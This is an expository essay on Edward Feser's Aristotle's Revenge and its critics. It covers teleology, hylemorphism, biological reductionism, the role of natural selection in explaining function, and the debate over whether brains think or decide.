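# Edward Feser's Aristotle's Revenge on neuroscience, computation and the reduction of mind

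## What does Aristotle's Revenge argue about science and the mind?

*Aristotle's Revenge* (2019) is a 515-page book on the philosophy of nature by Edward Feser, an American philosopher at Pasadena City College. Feser is a Thomist, meaning he works in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built much of his philosophy on Aristotle's. Feser wrote the book as a sequel to his *Scholastic Metaphysics* (2014), which he recommends for a fuller defence of his starting points. He later wrote a book on human nature, *Immortal Souls* (2024).

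Feser argues that modern science is compatible with Aristotle's metaphysics and in fact presupposes it. He defends a small set of general ideas about change, matter, form and purpose, but not Aristotle's physics. He rejects as outdated, for example, the doctrine that each kind of body has a natural place toward which it moves. He does not expect scientists to start using the general ideas in the laboratory. In *What Is the Philosophy of Nature?*, a sympathetic review, John G. Brungardt distinguishes Feser's aim of showing that the practice of science depends on Aristotelian principles from his aim of showing that its results make good sense on an Aristotelian reading.

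The first chapter sets out the Aristotelian philosophy of nature and its rival, which Feser calls the mechanical world picture. Chapter 2 is about scientists, and chapter 3 is about how much of reality their theories describe. The remaining chapters cover space, time and motion, then matter, then living things. Feser begins his general argument about the mind in chapter 2. He returns to the mind at the end of chapter 5, where he adopts and amends John Searle's case against treating the brain as a computer, and in the last pages of chapter 6, where his targets include Alex Rosenberg's claim that science has discredited introspection.

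### Actuality, potentiality and the four causes

The Greek philosopher Parmenides denied that anything can change, since whatever is new would have to come from nothing. Aristotle answered that there is a middle ground between being something and not being it, which is having the potential to become it. A green banana has a potential to be yellow that a pebble lacks, and ripening makes that potential actual. Feser uses the banana example in *Actuality, Potentiality, and Relativity's Block Universe* (2017), an earlier book chapter on time. He adds that the banana has to persist through the ripening. Otherwise one banana would have vanished and another appeared, and nothing would have changed colour.

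Hylemorphism applies the same distinction to what physical things consist of. Matter is what can take on a form, and form is what makes matter an actual thing of some kind. The same matter can take on different forms, as when wood becomes ash, and different pieces of matter can have the same form.

Aristotle's four causes are four ways to explain why a thing is as it is. The material cause of a hammock is what it is made of, the formal cause is how that material is arranged, the efficient cause is the person who tied it, and the final cause is what it is for. Final causality is also called teleology, which Feser warns in *Aristotle's Revenge* need not involve desire. In his sense, even the phosphorus in a match head is directed toward producing flame and heat. He finds teleology at several levels in nature, from bare causal tendencies like this one to rational human action. He also thinks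 teleology ultimately needs a divine cause, but this conclusion requires further premises, and he leaves it out of the philosophy of nature.

### Vines and hammocks

Feser's favourite illustration of the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic teleology comes from Tarzan. A liana vine has intrinsic teleology because, when nothing stops it, it naturally draws in water through its roots and grows toward the forest canopy. When Tarzan ties living vines into a hammock, the hammock has extrinsic teleology because the vines have no tendency of their own to serve as a bed, so he has to impose that end on them.

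In a later blog post, *Substance, teleology, and intentionality* (2023), Feser draws the contrast in two further ways. The vine's principle of change and stability lies inside it, whereas the hammock keeps its shape only as long as Tarzan keeps retying and pruning it. The vine also has a substantial form, which gives it properties and causal powers that do not reduce to those of its cells or molecules. The hammock has a merely accidental form, so its powers are those of the vines, together with Tarzan's intention to sleep on them. The post also covers aggregates, such as the tangle that would result if the hammock died, fell and rotted. If the tangle happened to hold back water, it would work like a dam, but nobody would have made it for that purpose and it would have no end of its own.

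As Feser (2014) explains, a thing is "natural" in this vocabulary if it has a substantial form, even if it is man-made. On his account, people equate "natural" with "not man-made" only because most things with accidental forms happen to be human products.

The distinction between substances and artifacts depends on the test of irreducible powers, so someone who expects chemistry to account for everything a vine does will classify the vine as a very complicated aggregate. The distinction therefore cannot serve as evidence against reductionism, the view that a whole is nothing over and above its parts. Feser needs independent evidence that reduction fails before he can say which things are substances.

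### The mechanical world picture

Feser traces the mechanical world picture to Descartes, Hobbes, Gassendi, Boyle and Locke in the seventeenth century. Its adherents model natural things on machines, so they drop substantial forms and intrinsic ends and keep matter and efficient causes only in a thinner sense. On this view, matter has size, shape, position and motion, while colour, sound, smell and warmth, as people experience them, belong to the perceiver's mind. *Aristotle, Call Your Office*, an essay in the magazine First Things, describes how the mechanical picture also places meaning and purpose in the mind, as things we find in our own thoughts and project onto a world that has neither. Feser grants that natural things are in some respects like machines and that taking them apart explains a good deal, but he denies that it explains everything.

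Monte Ransome Johnson (2020), in a review of *Aristotle's Revenge* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, complains that Feser defines the mechanical picture entirely by what it rejects, attributes it to nobody in particular, and conflates it with materialism, reductionism and naturalism. Johnson also finds that Feser offers little more than rhetorical questions to support one of his boldest claims, that an atheist cannot coherently hold the mechanical picture.

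In his reply, *Johnson on Aristotle's Revenge* (2020), Feser argues that the mechanical philosophers described matter in a way that leaves out consciousness and intentionality (the "aboutness" of thoughts). Descartes could therefore place both in God and in immaterial souls. An atheist who also rejects immaterial souls has to reduce consciousness and intentionality to matter or deny that they exist. Feser argues that reduction fails because the description of matter has already left them out, and that denial refutes itself.

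This argument is a problem for anyone who thinks the seventeenth-century list of material properties is complete. But a present-day materialist can treat the list as provisional and say that matter organised as a brain has properties Boyle never thought of. Feser also sees a way out along these lines, though he thinks it leads toward Aristotle. He advises atheists to follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel and consider a neo-Aristotelian view of nature.

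### From the scientist to Aristotle

Chapter 2 is about the people who do science. In it, Feser mainly uses retorsion arguments, which refute a claim by showing that anyone who asserts it presupposes what it denies. For example, anyone who says "I am not speaking" aloud is speaking.

Feser's central argument starts from the premise that science requires scientists who perceive and think. Perceiving and thinking involve change, so if there are scientists, change is real. Aristotelians define change as the actualising of a potential. So if there are scientists, the distinction between actuality and potentiality really applies to them. The argument is valid. In *Feser's failure in logic* (2020), a blogger quoted the key sentences and accused Feser of a fallacy, but withdrew the charge when a reader put the steps in the right order.

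The 2017 chapter gives the details, and the book covers the same material in its section on subjects of experience. When a scientist watches a needle move on a dial, the needle loses one position and gains another, and the observation would be useless if the needle at the end were a different one. Even on the more cautious assumption that the scientist observes only her own sensations, she has to be the same person at the end as at the start, and she has to have lost some sensations and gained others. The same is true of reasoning, since someone who infers "q" from "if p then q" and "p" moves from one conscious thought to another. If Donald Trump had the thought of the premises and Hillary Clinton, by coincidence, had the thought of the conclusion a moment later, nobody would have reasoned.

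Feser answers the sceptic who calls all this change an illusion by pointing out that the sceptic once believed in change, then considered some arguments, then gave the belief up, and that each of those was a change. He denies that this begs the question, because he takes the premise from the sceptic's own conduct, and he asks how anyone could even entertain the doubt in a changeless world. People who think relativity shows that time does not pass then face a dilemma. If they admit that scientists have experiences and thoughts, they have only moved change into the mind, and must still explain how a changing mind fits into a changeless world. If they deny it, they discard the evidence for relativity.

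This is a strong argument that some change is real, but it gives much less support to Aristotle's analysis of change. In the 2017 chapter Feser sets that analysis aside and discusses only whether change is real. Believers in temporal parts offer a rival analysis, on which a lasting thing is a series of stages, like the frames of a film, and it changes when its stages differ. In the book Feser replies, citing the philosopher David Oderberg, that people who hold this view deny change without admitting it. He may be right, but then the dispute is over what should count as change, and a believer in temporal parts can describe the scientist at the dial as a series of stages linked by memory and causation. The believer may be mistaken, but it is not obvious that she contradicts herself by saying this.

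Johnson has a different worry about retorsion, that Aristotle himself thought little of indirect proof. In the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle ranks direct positive proofs first, direct negative proofs second and reduction to absurdity last. A reduction to absurdity starts from a false premise, so it cannot explain why its conclusion holds. Feser answers that the best available kind of proof depends on the subject. Nobody can derive the principle of non-contradiction from something more basic, and Aristotle says in the *Metaphysics* that only the uneducated would ask for such a proof. The only way to answer someone who denies a principle like this is to show that he relies on it. Brungardt also holds that first principles allow only an indirect defence.

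That seems right for non-contradiction and change. The argument is weaker for the principle of sufficient reason, that everything has an explanation, which Feser also defends by retorsion. A physicist who believes that an atom decayed at one moment rather than another for no reason may be wrong, but she can still give and ask for reasons about other things. Her belief doesn't seem to undermine itself the way arguing oneself out of believing in change does.

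In their review of *Aristotle's Revenge* for *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*, Petter Sandstad and Ludger Jansen (2020) say that Feser often confuses what we need to understand things with what exists. For instance, he argues that one must already grasp a chemical substance at the everyday level before one can pick out its microscopic structure. They see this as a fact about the order in which we learn. They also see the principle of sufficient reason as a principle about intelligibility.

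Feser (2020), in *Sandstad and Jansen on Aristotle's Revenge*, rejects the charge. He says that in chemistry the microscopic facts would not exist in the specific way they do without the larger-scale ones, and that this is why we cannot understand them separately. On sufficient reason, he appeals to the Scholastic doctrine that being and truth are convertible, so that whatever exists is intelligible. He concedes that he might have treated the issue more thoroughly. The charge has little force against the argument about change, because a scientist's thinking is itself one of the things that exist. It has more force against the defence of sufficient reason, because Feser's answer draws on a doctrine that few scientists have heard of, and a researcher can expect to find explanations in her own field without holding that everything real must have one.

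### What physics leaves out

Even if the argument about change succeeds, it applies only to conscious subjects. Physicists describe everything else very successfully without mentioning potentialities, forms or ends, and many people conclude that the rest of nature contains none. Feser responds to this conclusion in Chapter 3.

Feser (2023) defends epistemic structural realism, the view that our best physical theories give us real knowledge of the world's structure (the relations that the equations describe) but not of the nature of the things that stand in those relations. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright. An equation stating that one quantity is the product of two others could describe force as mass times acceleration, or the area of a rectangle as the product of the lengths of its sides. The equation alone doesn't determine which it describes,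 and although further axioms narrow the choice, other interpretations always remain. Feser also appeals to the history of physics, in which the equations of a replaced theory often survive as a special case of the new one, while the old account of what they described is abandoned.

Some philosophers, including James Ladyman, go further and hold that only structure exists. Feser objects that relations need things to relate, so there must be more to reality than structure.

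René Ardell Fehr (2020), in the review *Edward Feser, Aristotle's Revenge*, singles out this part of the book and reports its main analogy, a blueprint. A blueprint contains much true information about a building, but it leaves out much that is there and includes things that are not, such as the curved line that marks the swing of a door. Feser's earlier chapter describes an aircraft engineer who plans for passengers weighing 152.5 pounds each. The aeroplane flies well, but that doesn't show that passengers have no taste in food, or even that any one of them weighs 152.5 pounds. Feser uses Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "the fallacy of misplaced concreteness" for the mistake of treating a mathematical description as the whole of what it describes.

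Johnson reads the retorsion arguments as the support for this structural realism, but Feser corrects him, saying that the two lines of argument are separate. Feser brings them together only at the end of chapter 3. There he concludes that the absence of potentialities and ends from physics is no evidence against them, because physicists' methods would not detect them even if they existed. He adds that Aristotelian concepts do apply to the conscious subject, who is part of the physical world, so there is reason to expect them to apply more widely.

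The negative half of this argument is convincing against anyone who argues from the equations alone, but it is compatible with many views besides Aristotelianism. Bertrand Russell held a version of structural realism without being an Aristotelian. Panpsychists, who believe that some form of experience is present throughout nature, start from the same gap in physics and fill it with experience. The argument also fits some sciences better than others. Much of neuroscience consists of anatomy, recordings and the effects of injury, and an objection to mathematical abstraction does not apply to most of that.

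The positive half of the argument depends on the subject's being a physical thing. A follower of Descartes could agree that minds have potentialities and ends but deny that this tells us anything about bodies, which is presumably why Feser spends a good part of chapter 2 on the embodiment of thought and perception. Even then, he claims only that we have reason to expect potentialities and ends in the rest of nature, and he still has to show examples in the remaining chapters. Johnson doubts that he does so for physics. Feser suggests that relativity, on its most natural reading, describes a wholly actual world, and quantum mechanics a world that is merely potential until measurement. Johnson replies that neither theory uses the distinction between actual and potential, so it is unclear what the distinction adds to their interpretation.

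### Elimination, reduction and Aristotle's account of the subject

Feser's arguments give very unequal support to three distinct claims: that thinking subjects exist, that they cannot be reduced to their physical parts, and that Aristotle described them correctly.

The physicist Arthur Eddington wrote that he was sitting at two tables, the solid, coloured one he had always known and a scientific one that was mostly empty space. In an October 2023 post on Cartwright's case against reductionism, Feser uses the passage to distinguish eliminativists, who say that the familiar table does not exist, from reductionists, who say that it exists and is nothing more than the scientific one. Retorsion works against an eliminativist about the mind, who has to think in order to deny that anyone thinks, but as it stands it does not work against a reductionist. Someone who identifies the belief that it is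 raining with a type of brain process accepts that people have beliefs, watch dials and draw conclusions, and is offering a theory of what those activities are.

Feser argues in the same post that supposed reductions tend to be eliminations. When physicists equate temperature with the mean kinetic energy of molecules, he says, they remove temperature as people had always understood it from the physical world and leave it at most as a sensation. If the same were true of thought, reducing the mind would eliminate it, and the retorsion argument would apply after all. But this has to be shown case by case, since people who learned that water is H₂O still believed that water existed.

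The case for Aristotle's own account needs further argument. Feser remarks in the book that contemporary philosophers have developed a large body of anti-reductionist argument almost entirely without Aristotelian influence. Johnson replies that, if so, one can accept those arguments without adopting the Aristotelian doctrines. It is also unclear which things in nature are composed of matter and form. Discussing *Scholastic Metaphysics*, the philosopher Paul Symington suggested that the analysis might hold only for basic particles. Feser (2014) had allowed this as an abstract possibility, and Symington thought Feser had given no good reason to reject it. In that case, actuality and potentiality would be real, but a human being would still be only a collection of particles.

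Sandstad and Jansen also question whether the theory is consistent. They ask how copper or cats can bring new and irreducible powers if prime matter, the bare potential that underlies every physical thing, already contains the higher forms virtually. Feser replies that a potential needs the right cause to actualise it. A rag soaked in gasoline can burn, but a cool breeze will not light it. His reply removes the contradiction but leaves open which causes produce a new power such as thought.

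A separate, smaller dispute is over how far the account is Aristotle's own. Johnson observes that the bibliography lists only one work by Aristotle, and Glenn Ellmers, reviewing the book for Law & Liberty, complained that Feser pays too little attention to Aristotle's own words. In *A further reply to Glenn Ellmers* (2019), Feser grants that his subject is the broad Aristotelian tradition, not Aristotle's texts.

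Feser defended the book again in *In Defense of Aristotle's Revenge* (2020), part of a symposium in the *American Catholic Philosophical Quarterly* that also included remarks by the physicist Stephen Barr. Sean Hayden, in *Review Essay on Faith and Science* (2024), questions whether science depends logically on this metaphysics in the way Feser proposes, and suggests that a different kind of mathematical modelling might do more to help us understand biological form. People depended on digestion long before anyone had a theory of it, and scientists could likewise depend on change without depending on Aristotle's theory of it. Feser claims that they depend on real potentialities, whatever theory they hold. To establish this, he has to defeat the rival accounts of change. Scientific practice fits several of them equally well, so he needs the metaphysics of his first chapter and of *Scholastic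 Metaphysics* to do it.

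## Can biology explain living things as machines?

On page 43 of *Aristotle's Revenge*, in a passage that Johnson quotes, Feser says that Aristotelians have always accepted the comparison of living things to machines up to a point, and that any complete explanation of a thing includes an account of how its parts work together. But he thinks a complete explanation of an organism must also mention its substantial form and the ends toward which it tends by nature. He also denies that plants, animals and human beings are just increasingly complicated arrangements of the same stuff. He defends these claims over 25 pages in section 6.1, "Against biological reductionism".

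### What makes a thing alive

The science writer Ferris Jabr argued in The New York Times that nothing is really alive, because no definition of life is accepted by everyone, viruses are a borderline case, and living and lifeless things consist of the same particles. Feser (2014), in *Stop it, you're killing me!*, answers with the Scholastic definition of life, which distinguishes two kinds of causal process. A transeunt process ends in something outside its cause, as when one rock knocks into another. An immanent process ends within its cause and tends to the cause's own good, as when an animal digests a meal. On this definition, living things exhibit both kinds of process and lifeless things only the first.

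On this account, growth and reproduction follow from the nature of a living thing but do not make up that nature. A mule is therefore alive even though it cannot reproduce, just as a three-legged cat is still a cat, though a defective one. Feser treats whether viruses are alive as an empirical question. He thinks such hard cases reflect gaps in our knowledge rather than vagueness in nature.

Feser excludes computer viruses, which might also seem to act for their own good, because programmers imposed their way of operating from outside and they therefore have only an accidental form. The definition thus relies on the distinction between substances and artifacts, and the words "its own good" already refer to an end. A biologist can describe digestion as a series of reactions that keep an animal's chemistry within certain limits without overlooking any observation. Persuading someone who doubts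 that organisms have real ends will take a further argument, most obviously one based on biological function.

### Two explanations of the heart

A mechanist explains a heartbeat by the heart's parts. Cells in the upper right chamber fire rhythmically, the signal spreads through the muscle, the chambers contract in turn, and valves keep the blood moving in one direction. To explain why animals have hearts at all, the mechanist adds a history that involves only efficient causes. Feser (2025) sets out this history fairly in *Life, Reproduction, and the Paradox of Evolution*. Hearts first arose by random mutation, they pumped blood, and animals that had them left more offspring than animals that did not.

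An Aristotelian such as Feser can accept all of this and add that the heart is for pumping. Pumping serves the good of the animal, whether or not anybody is there to describe it that way. The heart also makes a thumping sound, but that isn't its function, and an animal whose heart pumped silently would be no worse off. A fluttering heart has gone wrong by a standard that comes from the nature of the animal, whereas a water pump can go wrong only by the standards of the people who made or use it.

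Philosophers who want to keep functions without real ends have two main theories. Robert Cummins identifies a part's function with its causal role in a larger system. Feser repeats the standard objection that a part has effects that aren't functions, such as the thumping of the heart. Ruth Millikan holds that the heart's function is to pump because pumping helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. Thumping didn't help them, so Feser needs a different objection to her theory.

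### Do lifeless things have ends?

A heart's function is only one sort of end in Feser's scheme. In the first chapter of the book, Feser distinguishes at least five levels of intrinsic teleology:

1. the bare pointing of a cause toward its characteristic effect, as when phosphorus produces flame (he takes this "stripped-down" notion from the philosopher Paul Hoffman)
2. inorganic processes with several stages, such as the water cycle and the rock cycle
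3. the unconscious teleology of plants
4. the conscious teleology of animals
5. rational human thought and action

In Law & Liberty's *Aristotle Versus the Aristotelians*, Ellmers accepts that acorns, dogs and people have ends, but not that phosphorus or ice do. He says ice cools its surroundings because frozen water is cold, and there is no further "why". He asks whether ice that causes frostbite is fulfilling its final cause. In *On Reviewing Imaginary Books*, Feser replies that Ellmers treats all teleology as one kind, when it has several levels. At the first level, Feser says, a cause merely aims at an outcome, which need not be good for anything. Parts serve the good of a whole only from the third level up.

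Ellmers then complained that this "just means that a cause has an effect", which is a tautology. Feser answered that it can't be a tautology, because followers of David Hume deny it. They hold that nothing in a cause points to its effect and that the two are only loosely connected. Feser holds that phosphorus yields flame, rather than frost or nothing at all, because it is directed toward flame.

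That answers the charge of tautology. But a philosopher can reject Hume, believe that phosphorus has a real power to burn, and still see no reason to call the burning an end. Simple teleology at the bottom level also gives rather little support to the higher levels, since Feser claims only that it makes complex teleology more plausible. Even if he is right about phosphorus, he still has to show that hearts have real functions, and Darwinians think they can explain hearts without such functions.

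### Natural selection and function

The book's section on this subject (pages 406 to 420) is titled "Natural selection is teleological". In a blog post that makes the claim more briefly, Feser (2013) says that the terms "function" and "selection for" are irreducibly teleological, so a naturalist who finds no directedness in nature is not entitled to use them. He relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that every attempt to define such terms without teleology leaves it indeterminate what a trait was selected for. Feser's book devotes ten pages to criticisms of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which Fodor wrote with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini.

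A hostile blog post, Evolving Thoughts' *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection* (2010), gives the usual example. A frog that shoots out its tongue when a fly crosses its field of view could be adapted to catching flies or to catching small moving black objects. If the two always coincided in the frog's pond, its ancestors would have eaten equally well either way. The blogger, who had not read the book, wrote that if this was really Fodor's argument against natural selection, it was childish.

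A better reply is that frogs survived because flies are nourishing, and black specks as such are not, so the causal history does favour one description. For the same reason, the heart's causal history favours pumping over thumping as its function. It is harder to settle what the frog's visual system is for *detecting*, since the system responds to size, colour and movement and cannot test for nourishment. Fodor's problem is therefore more serious for theories of what a mental state is about than for theories of what an organ does. A determined naturalist can also accept Fodor's reasoning and conclude that nature contains only the appearance of functions. Feser calls this a radical eliminativism. One could accept it about the heart, but it is much harder to accept about one's own reasoning.

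Feser's 2025 paper starts instead with the philosopher Peter Geach's argument that natural selection operates only on things that already reproduce, so it cannot explain how reproduction began. John Haldane adds that copying differs from not copying in kind, not in degree, just as adding sides to a polygon never produces a circle. Feser uses this point against Millikan, arguing that her theory defines a function by what helped ancestors to reproduce and is therefore circular when applied to reproduction itself.

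The biologist Stephen Rothman also argues that reproduction gives the individual no survival advantage, since a cell that divides ceases to exist. This argument is weak because selection depends on how many descendants an organism leaves. Feser says the main argument doesn't need it.

Geach seems right that selection did not produce the first thing that reproduced, but it doesn't follow that reproduction has an end. Haldane argued that even the simplest copying needs channels through which features pass from one generation to the next, and that these channels must be explained too. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, debating him, replied that simple replicators are improbable but could arise given enough time, and that scientists who speculate about them mention no such channels. Feser answers that copying requires something of the sort, whatever scientists call it. A chemist will ask why ordinary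 attraction between molecules could not serve as a channel. Feser grants that some other evolutionary process may have produced reproduction. He concludes that Darwinians have lost their grounds for ruling out a teleological one, a more modest claim than the book's heading makes. This conclusion also doesn't affect Millikan's account of the heart, because the heart evolved long after reproduction did.

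### Genes and the whole organism

A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same body carry nearly the same DNA. What each becomes depends on which genes are active, and that depends on the rest of the cell and its surroundings. This counts against genetic reductionism, the view that an organism's genes explain what it is and how it develops. Daniel De Haan, following the philosopher William Jaworski, writes in a chapter of Simpson, Koons and Teh's *Neo-Aristotelian Perspectives on Contemporary Science* (2018) that a strand of DNA may have the same atomic properties inside a cell as outside it, but works as a gene only when the cell uses it in its activities.

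Many philosophers of biology had given up on reducing genetics to molecular biology for reasons that don't depend on Aristotle. David Hull argued in 1974 that one Mendelian gene, the kind that accounts for patterns of inheritance, can correspond to many molecular genes, and vice versa. The philosopher of biology John Dupré thinks later discoveries have made the mismatch worse than Hull could have known. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Genetics and Philosophy*, reports a consensus that Watson and Crick did not reduce the gene when they found its molecular structure.

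Such results show that two sets of concepts do not correspond. They are compatible with every gene consisting only of molecules, and one can accept them without believing in substantial forms. This supports Johnson's remark about page 398 of the book, that readers can accept its anti-reductionist arguments without the Aristotelian doctrines. Brungardt considers Feser's use of writers from outside his school a strength, because it shows that readers can reach these conclusions without loyalty to it, and cites the pages on holism in biology as an example. Feser replies to Johnson that analytic philosophers commonly use the word "Aristotelian" as broadly as he does. That is a fair defense of the label, but Johnson's point is also about what the arguments require.

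### Organisation without substantial forms

The new mechanists make the same difficulty more pressing. In a 2000 paper, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. William Bechtel's definition is similar. When a nerve cell releases a neurotransmitter, for example, a change in voltage opens calcium channels, calcium flows in, and small sacs containing the neurotransmitter fuse with the cell membrane and release it. A neuroscientist explains the release by showing which parts do what, where and in what order.

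These philosophers do not think that organisms are machines. Many of the mechanisms they describe work by chance. The same nerve impulse, for example, may release one packet of neurotransmitter, several or none. They also distinguish a mechanism from a heap, since rearranging the parts of a cell destroys it, while a pile of sand has the same mass however its grains are arranged. Craver insists that organised wholes can do things that their parts cannot do individually.

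De Haan concludes that new mechanism and hylemorphism are compatible and often differ only in wording. On both views, organisation is real and a whole can persist while matter passes through it, as when an animal breathes. He discusses three apparent conflicts. The first is that hylemorphists distinguish the form of a whole substance from the forms of its powers, and new mechanists do not. De Haan replies that new mechanism is a philosophy of science, not a general theory of what exists, and does not rule the distinction out. The second is that Craver and Bechtel reject causation from a whole to its parts, because they think causes and effects must be distinct, and a whole is made up of its parts. De Haan considers this largely a matter of words, because Aristotle's formal cause was never a whole pushing on its parts. The third is over ends, on which the new mechanists themselves disagree.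 Craver thinks functions depend on what the investigator wants to know, so someone diagnosing a heart condition could treat thumping as the heart's function. Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini reply that the heart is for pumping blood, whatever anyone's interests are.

The comparison gives Feser only limited support, because if the two views are compatible, a biologist can adopt the new mechanism without the Aristotelian one. Steven French, reviewing the volume, welcomes De Haan's proposal but finds that the contributors tend to explain substantial form by metaphor. One of them compares an organism to a whirlpool, which keeps its shape as water passes through. French observes that fluid mechanics explains how a whirlpool works, and he doubts that readers will come away with a similar understanding of substantial form.

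In *Hylomorphism*, Simpson (2023) argues that a composite thing has irreducible powers of its own only if its form transforms its matter, so that the powers of the parts are grounded in the whole. A new mechanist would normally explain the powers of the whole by its parts and their organisation. Biologists on both sides could agree about every experiment and still disagree about which view is right.

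### Are the parts really there?

Koons explains in *Aristotle, God and the Quantum* that, on the Aristotelian view, grains are more fundamental than the heap they form, but an organism is more fundamental than its organs, which get their reality and causal powers from its life. Feser extends this idea to chemistry, holding that hydrogen exists in water only "virtually", not as an actual substance.

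In *Symington on Scholastic Metaphysics* (2014), Feser argues that hydrogen is not actually present in water, because if it were, we should be able to burn it. He considers the reply that oxygen merely blocks hydrogen's power to burn, as brain damage can block a person's ability to speak. He answers that blocking is the exception, whereas the hydrogen in water can never be burned.

But a chemist would expect water not to burn, because burning hydrogen means combining it with oxygen, and in water that has already happened. Hydrogen also keeps some of its properties in water. Hospital scanners make images of the brain by detecting the magnetic behaviour of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in the body's water. Feser allows that hydrogen is present in some sense, so this evidence does not refute him, but it makes "virtually" seem to mean only that the atoms are there and bonded.

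In their review, Sandstad and Jansen worry about how new powers can arise from matter that already contains them virtually. They also think Feser confuses possibilities with dispositions, and that this limits what virtual existence can explain. Their example is a fermion, such as an electron, which can become part of a cow but has no disposition to do so.

### Plants, animals and human beings

The last part of section 6.1 defends Aristotle's hierarchy, in which plants feed, grow and reproduce, animals also perceive and move themselves, and human beings also reason. Feser's 2014 posts match each boundary to a problem that reductionists have not solved. The origin of life is the problem at the boundary between lifeless matter and life. Qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red, are the problem at the boundary between plants and animals. Propositional attitudes, states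 such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so, are the problem at the boundary between animals and human beings.

Any of these three problems may yet be solved, and they are not equally good evidence for a real break in nature. Someone who had no idea how the first cell arose could still explain, reaction by reaction, what a bacterium does today. But even a complete description of an animal's nervous system would appear to leave open the question of qualia, meaning what the animal feels, if anything. So the case for a break is much stronger at sensation and thought than at life.

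If organisms do come before their parts, sensation and thought belong to the whole organism. A dog sees with its eyes and brain, just as it digests with its stomach. A new mechanist can agree that the whole dog sees, and then try to explain its seeing by the organised activity of neurons. The Aristotelian adds that the neurons get their powers from the living dog. Yet neuroscientists routinely keep slices of brain tissue alive in a dish, where the cells keep firing for hours. An Aristotelian can answer that the experimenter supplies the warmth, oxygen and nutrients that the animal used to supply, and that nobody thinks the slice sees anything.

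## Can neuroscience show that the brain does our thinking and choosing?

Neuroscientists often write as if the brain, rather than the whole animal, sees and thinks. Francis Crick wrote that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Some writers go further and claim that brain research has explained the mind away or shown that free will is an illusion. The philosopher Tyler Burge called such claims "neurobabble" in The New York Times, and Feser borrowed the word for the section of *Aristotle's Revenge* titled "Against neurobabble" (pages 442 to 456).

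Feser had covered the same ground in two blog posts. In *Against “neurobabble”* (2011) he discusses what brain research can show about the mind in general. In *Reading Rosenberg, Part VIII* (2012) he answers the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who draws large conclusions from two well-known findings, Benjamin Libet's experiments on voluntary movement and the condition called blindsight. In both posts Feser recommends *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003, second edition 2022), by the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker.

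### Why Bennett and Hacker say that brains cannot decide

Bennett and Hacker start from the way we apply psychological words. If a little girl sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it there, we say she thinks the cat is under the sofa. They call such behaviour a criterion for thinking so, meaning that the connection is part of what the word "thinks" means, not something discovered by experiment. They accept that someone can have a thought without showing it, so they are not behaviourists. But they hold that we can sensibly ascribe a thought, truly or falsely, only to the kind of thing that could show it in its behaviour. A brain cannot search under the sofa or look puzzled when the cat isn't there. So on their view "her brain thinks the cat is under the sofa" is senseless rather than false, and no experiment could confirm it.

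They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for "part", because it attributes to a part what belongs only to the whole. Saying that an aeroplane's engines fly would be the same mistake, since only the whole aeroplane flies. They make an exception for sensations, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

*Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (Bennett and Hacker, 2006) traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that saying the soul is angry is like saying that it weaves or builds. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be blind. In 1971 Anthony Kenny warned against a "homunculus fallacy" in theories of the mind. In the crudest form of this fallacy, according to *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014), a theorist explains a person's abilities by putting a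 little man inside the person, and then has to explain the little man's abilities too. Bennett and Hacker think neuroscientists who reject Descartes's immaterial soul have mostly assigned its functions to the brain and kept the rest of his account.

### Searle, Dennett and Figdor reply

John Searle thinks consciousness occurs in the brain, much as digestion occurs in the stomach. He accuses Bennett and Hacker of confusing the rules for using a word with the thing it stands for. We learn to say "pain" from winces and groans, he argues, but pain is something else, and the rules for the word don't settle where it is. Christopher Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, finds this unfair, because Bennett and Hacker never equate pain with pain behaviour. They are making a claim about what kind of thing can be in pain. Still, Searle could ask why our rules for a word should settle that question either.

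He also objects that the brain is part of a person's body and not of the person, so the supposed error is a category mistake, not a mistake about parts. Bennett and Hacker answer that Jack's brain is as much a part of Jack as his legs are. When Searle says that human beings are embodied brains, they reply that he would then be seven inches tall. Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, concede that ascribing something to the wrong subject is not strictly a fallacy, since it isn't an argument. They keep the name "mereological fallacy" because such ascriptions lead people into invalid arguments.

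Daniel Dennett agrees that brains do not have beliefs in the full sense. But he thinks researchers have found parts of the brain doing things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and that we can reasonably say these parts "sort of" believe, as a small child sort of believes that her daddy is a doctor. He avoids Kenny's regress by making the little men stupider at each level, until a machine could do their work. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can at least point to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, and that no part of a brain can do anything like that. They also deny that such talk explains much. After surgeons cut the fibres joining the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient behaves oddly in certain tests, and some researchers say that one half doesn't know what the other has seen. Bennett and Hacker think this only redescribes the odd behaviour.

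Carrie Figdor goes further than Dennett in *Pieces of Mind* (2018), arguing that scientists mean such words literally and are entitled to. One of her examples is a mathematical model of decision-making in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The model predicts how fast and how accurately people choose, and researchers have also fitted it to fruit flies. Another example is a model of learning from the difference between expected and actual reward, which researchers have extended to single neurons. Figdor concludes that "decide" and "expect" refer to the same processes in each case. She thinks the rules for psychological words can change, just as chemists refined the use of "gold" when they discovered the metal's atomic number.

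García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, objects that the fly researchers assumed that flies make decisions and asked only whether a mutation affected their speed and accuracy. Smortchkova, in the book review *Pieces of Mind*, points out that such models were already very abstract when psychologists first applied them to people, so the word extended to neurons may not be the everyday one.

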